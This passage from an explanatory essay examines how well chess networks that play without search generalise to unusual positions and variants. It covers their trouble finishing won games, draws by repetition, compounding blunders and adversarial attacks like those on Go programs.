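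They used about 1,000 positions of each kind. The last column leaves out positions where Stockfish could not list ten moves.

| Test positions | Move is legal | Stockfish's top move | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
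| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network mostly followed the rules even in these unusual positions. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, it made only four illegal moves, and each time it tried to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. It made a legal move in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pinned piece. Even with up to 15 white knights on the board, nine in ten of its moves were legal. The network must have learned how each piece moves in a way that does not depend on the usual mix of pieces.

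The model also found good moves in the puzzles with promoted pieces, solving 54.7% of them from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that difference could be due to chance.

In game positions with promoted pieces, however, the network picked Stockfish's top move only about half as often as in ordinary positions. Part of this drop may be due to the measure, because a side with three queens usually has many ways to win and it matters little which one Stockfish prefers. Puzzles mostly avoid this problem because they normally have only one good move.

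The starting positions are clearer evidence that the network relies on habit. In 695 of the 959 non-standard Chess960 positions, it moved its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares forward. Stockfish chose one of those moves in only 267 positions, and its choice depended much more on how the pieces were arranged. The 88.8% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because these positions have at most 20 legal moves, so a random one would be in the top ten at least half the time.

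In the positions crowded with knights and rooks, the network's choices were hardly better than random. By a rough count, such positions often have 70 or more legal moves, so a random move would be among the top ten about one time in seven.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. The network scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network's weakness there extended beyond the opening.

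On Lichess, by contrast, the network had almost the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in bullet (1550). The researchers suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens them too, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. That is plausible, but the Lichess ratings are hard to trust, because the network scored 30% in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally imply a rating near 1890. The games against Stockfish are better evidence, because the opponents were the same in standard chess and Chess960.

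Neither team compared networks of different sizes in Chess960, so we do not know whether scale helps. Comparing the two teams' networks cannot answer the question either, because Mészáros and colleagues' network is 30 times larger than DeepMind's 9M network but much weaker at ordinary chess. Adding Chess960 games to the training data would probably help, but only by making the positions familiar. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) report in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* that planning by search made language models significantly stronger at both ordinary chess and Chess960.

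### Won positions that the network does not finish

The highest of the 128 bins that DeepMind's networks predict starts at 127/128, or 99.2%, and solving the win-percentage formula for that value gives

ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316 centipawns.

Every advantage of more than about 13 pawns therefore has the same label, and so does every forced checkmate, whether it takes one move or twenty. A perfect predictor of these labels would rate all such moves equally and have to choose among them arbitrarily. A real network's estimates differ slightly, but the labels do not tie those differences to how near the win is.

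The essay *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* gives the example of a king and rook against a lone king. Nearly every move keeps the position winning, so DeepMind's network can switch between winning plans without ever giving checkmate.

Ruoss and colleagues describe a game between their 9M network and a human rated 2145. The network could force mate in three moves by giving check with its knight on h6. It gave check on d6 instead, which still wins but takes five moves to mate. The network evaluates each position afresh, so it may switch plans on the next move. The longer it takes to finish, the more chances it has to blunder, so it can draw or even lose a game it had practically won.

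The researchers used Stockfish to prevent some of these failures. When the network gave all five of its top moves a win percentage above 99%, the program also evaluated them with Stockfish. If the evaluations agreed, the program played the move that Stockfish rated highest of the five.

The workaround affects what the Lichess ratings measure, including the largest network's 2299 and 2895, because the paper describes it as part of playing against humans and bots. The paper does not specify whether the networks also used it in the tournament. The instructions in the project's code repository, Google DeepMind's *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), do not mention it. The repository lists a tournament script but no program for playing on Lichess.

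Stockfish chose moves only when the network was already winning easily, so the network reached those positions without its help. But Stockfish probably turned some draws into wins, so the Lichess ratings are those of a player that had help from a search-based chess engine at the end of some games.

The problem lies mainly in the labels, which omit how many moves a forced mate takes. Leela's developers addressed a similar need by adding an output that predicts how many plies remain in the game (Haque, 2021). If such an output is accurate, a player can choose the shortest win at every move. The player doesn't need to remember an earlier plan, because each move brings it closer to mate. A larger network or more games would not solve DeepMind's problem, since the labels would still give every forced mate the same value.

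### Draws by repetition

A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. DeepMind's networks receive only the current position as input, so they cannot detect whether it has occurred before. A position that is winning the first time it occurs can later be one move from a draw, and training cannot teach a network to distinguish the two cases because its input is the same in both.

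Ruoss and colleagues added a simple check to their program. If a move would cause a third repetition, the program replaces the network's estimate for that move with 50%, the value of a draw. This keeps the network from accidentally repeating a winning position a third time, but does not help it avoid lines in which the opponent can force a repetition.

The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained has the same weakness, and they report that opponents can easily draw against it by repetition. It drew 41% of its bullet games and 35% of its blitz games on Lichess, compared with 5% of its tournament games in ordinary chess, where Stockfish could detect upcoming repetitions. The researchers do not count repetitions separately, so some of the Lichess draws may have had other causes.

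These draws happen because the network receives only the current board, so they are weak evidence about its ability to plan. A search program given the same input would also not know which positions had occurred earlier in the game. Giving the network the game's history, as Leela's developers do, fixes the problem.

A network that moves back and forth indecisively in a won position may repeat the position three times and lose half a point to a draw, even though none of its moves would be a mistake according to its labels.

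### One blunder in a long game

A player that is right almost every time can still lose often, because it has to be right for a whole game. If it blunders on 1% of its moves, and each blunder is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in 40 moves is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

A player with a 1% chance of blundering on each move has a 55% chance of blundering at least once in 80 moves, which is one reason taking too long to finish a won game is dangerous. Over 40 moves, cutting the blunder rate to 0.1% lowers the chance from about 33% to about 4%.

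Imitation can lead to repeated mistakes through a common form of distribution shift. A network that learns from an expert's games trains on the positions the expert reaches. After its first mistake, it may face a position the expert would have avoided, where its training is less useful and another mistake is more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. They considered a task with *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On average over the positions that the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

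*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

The learner's chance of departing from the expert at some point is at most *T*ε. In the worst case, every step after that has the maximum cost of 1, and there can be up to *T* such steps, so the extra cost is at most *T* × *T*ε. With 40 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 16, out of a maximum total cost of 40. If the learner recovered immediately after each mistake, the extra cost would be about 0.4.

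The quadratic bound is too loose for chess. A game has a single result, so a loss counts the same whether one blunder or ten led to it. If a loss counts as 1 and everything else as 0, imperfect imitation adds at most *T*ε to the chance of losing, which grows in proportion to the length of the game rather than its square.

Even this smaller bound is not useful for the networks discussed here, because ε includes every departure from the expert, even harmless ones. The small DeepMind networks differ from Stockfish's top choice in more than a third of positions. Over 40 moves, *T*ε would be about 15, which does not constrain a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

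DeepMind's training data also doesn't fit the assumption that the learner sees only positions the expert reached. Stockfish labelled positions from games between people of all levels, so the network could learn what to do after many kinds of human mistake. This resembles a remedy Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, in which the expert labels the positions the learner reaches.

Leela-CF learned from a searching player's games, so it fits the assumption more closely. Self-play training by Miłosz and colleagues removed the mismatch but made Leela-CF only slightly stronger. Perhaps the mismatch does little harm in chess, or perhaps the training was too short to undo its effects.

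Chess masters found that a single tactical error could explain most of the DeepMind network's losses to bots. This finding fits the simple 33% calculation and does not require one mistake to cause the next. It does not rule that out either, because a strong bot punishes the first serious blunder, so later ones hardly affect the result. Comparing the network's blunder rate before and after its first error, in positions of similar difficulty, would show whether one mistake makes others more likely.

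People punish blunders less reliably than engines do. In a comment on *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, one of the network's developers wrote that it had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans and had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. These results were unpublished, and the opponents ranged from beginners to grandmasters, so they do not give a blunder rate. But they are consistent with people failing to punish many of the network's errors.

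Scaling has reduced such errors, since DeepMind's largest network failed fewer than half as many puzzles as its smallest. It is less clear whether further scaling would remove the rest, and Ruoss and colleagues became more cautious about this. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that their experiments suggested scaling would eventually close the gap to Stockfish, though they could not promise it. In the final version, they suggest that closing it may require better architectures or training methods rather than larger networks.

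### Opponents who look for weaknesses

The 33% calculation treats blunders as random, but a network that always plays its top choice repeats a blunder whenever the position recurs. An opponent who finds one way to win can try to repeat the whole game. Ruoss and colleagues guarded against this on Lichess by adding a little randomness to the network's first five moves. They still could not rule out that someone who played it many times would find weaknesses and reliably exploit them.

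Ordinary ratings do not measure this risk, because most opponents play the network only a few times and do not study it. DeepMind has published the networks' weights, so an attacker could also test lines in private against an exact copy.

The best evidence on what a determined attacker can do comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that learned from self-play with search, much as Leela did. This opponent won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman.

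The attacking program does not play Go well in general. In its best-known method, it lets KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones with a ring-shaped group, then surrounds that group. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The method is simple enough that strong human players have learned it and beaten Go programs without a computer's help.

Players that use search can therefore fail in this way too. A search relies on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, so if the network rates a group as very safe, the search may explore few of the moves that threaten it. The Go results show more clearly that strong average play can hide serious gaps than that a lack of search causes them.

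More training has helped mainly against attacks that the defenders already knew about. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the same ring. Small variations should not have fooled programs that had learned a general way to work out whether a group can survive.

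Chess may be less vulnerable than Go, where a large group can be in danger for a long time before the capture. But DeepMind's network has lost to short tactics that its opponents did not plan in advance, so an attacker who could choose the position would probably find more such tactics.

### Changed goals and rules

A program that searches with a model of the game can adapt to a new goal by looking for sequences of moves that achieve it. A network trained to output good chess moves has no input for the goal, so it gives the same answer for the same board whatever the goal is. Changing its behaviour normally requires new training data.

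Mészáros and colleagues tested this with Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White tries to checkmate Black, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because it assumes that both sides are trying to give checkmate, so the researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. Even a program that searches needs someone to supply the new rules and goal before it can play a variant like this.

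The network made a legal move 96% of the time, even though the boards were very unlike its training data. But it came last in the tournament with a score of 15%, behind even the weakest setting of Fairy-Stockfish. On Lichess its Horde rating was 1178, higher than only 8.4% of players.

The network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) As Black, the network captured pieces and did better than it did as White, where it had the usual goal and an army of pawns. The researchers take this as a sign that it adapted to Black's new goal. But every version of Fairy-Stockfish also won more games as Black than as White. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could have won some games as Black without adapting to the new goal.

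The researchers tested only one size of network in Horde, so the results do not show whether larger networks adapt better. Training on Horde games would presumably help, but the network would then be learning a new game rather than adapting a plan to it.

A network that predicts outcomes instead of moves may not need retraining for smaller changes of goal. Suppose a draw in the last game of a match is no better than a loss. One move leads to a certain draw, and another gives a 45% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing. With a draw worth half a win, the first move scores 50% and the second 45%, so a player that maximises its expected score takes the draw. Haque describes an output in Leela that predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A program with that output can switch to the move most likely to win.

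A program can't use DeepMind's single win percentage to play for a draw, because 50% could mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. It could play for a loss by choosing the move with the lowest value, but the estimates would be unreliable because Stockfish's labels assume that both sides are trying to win.
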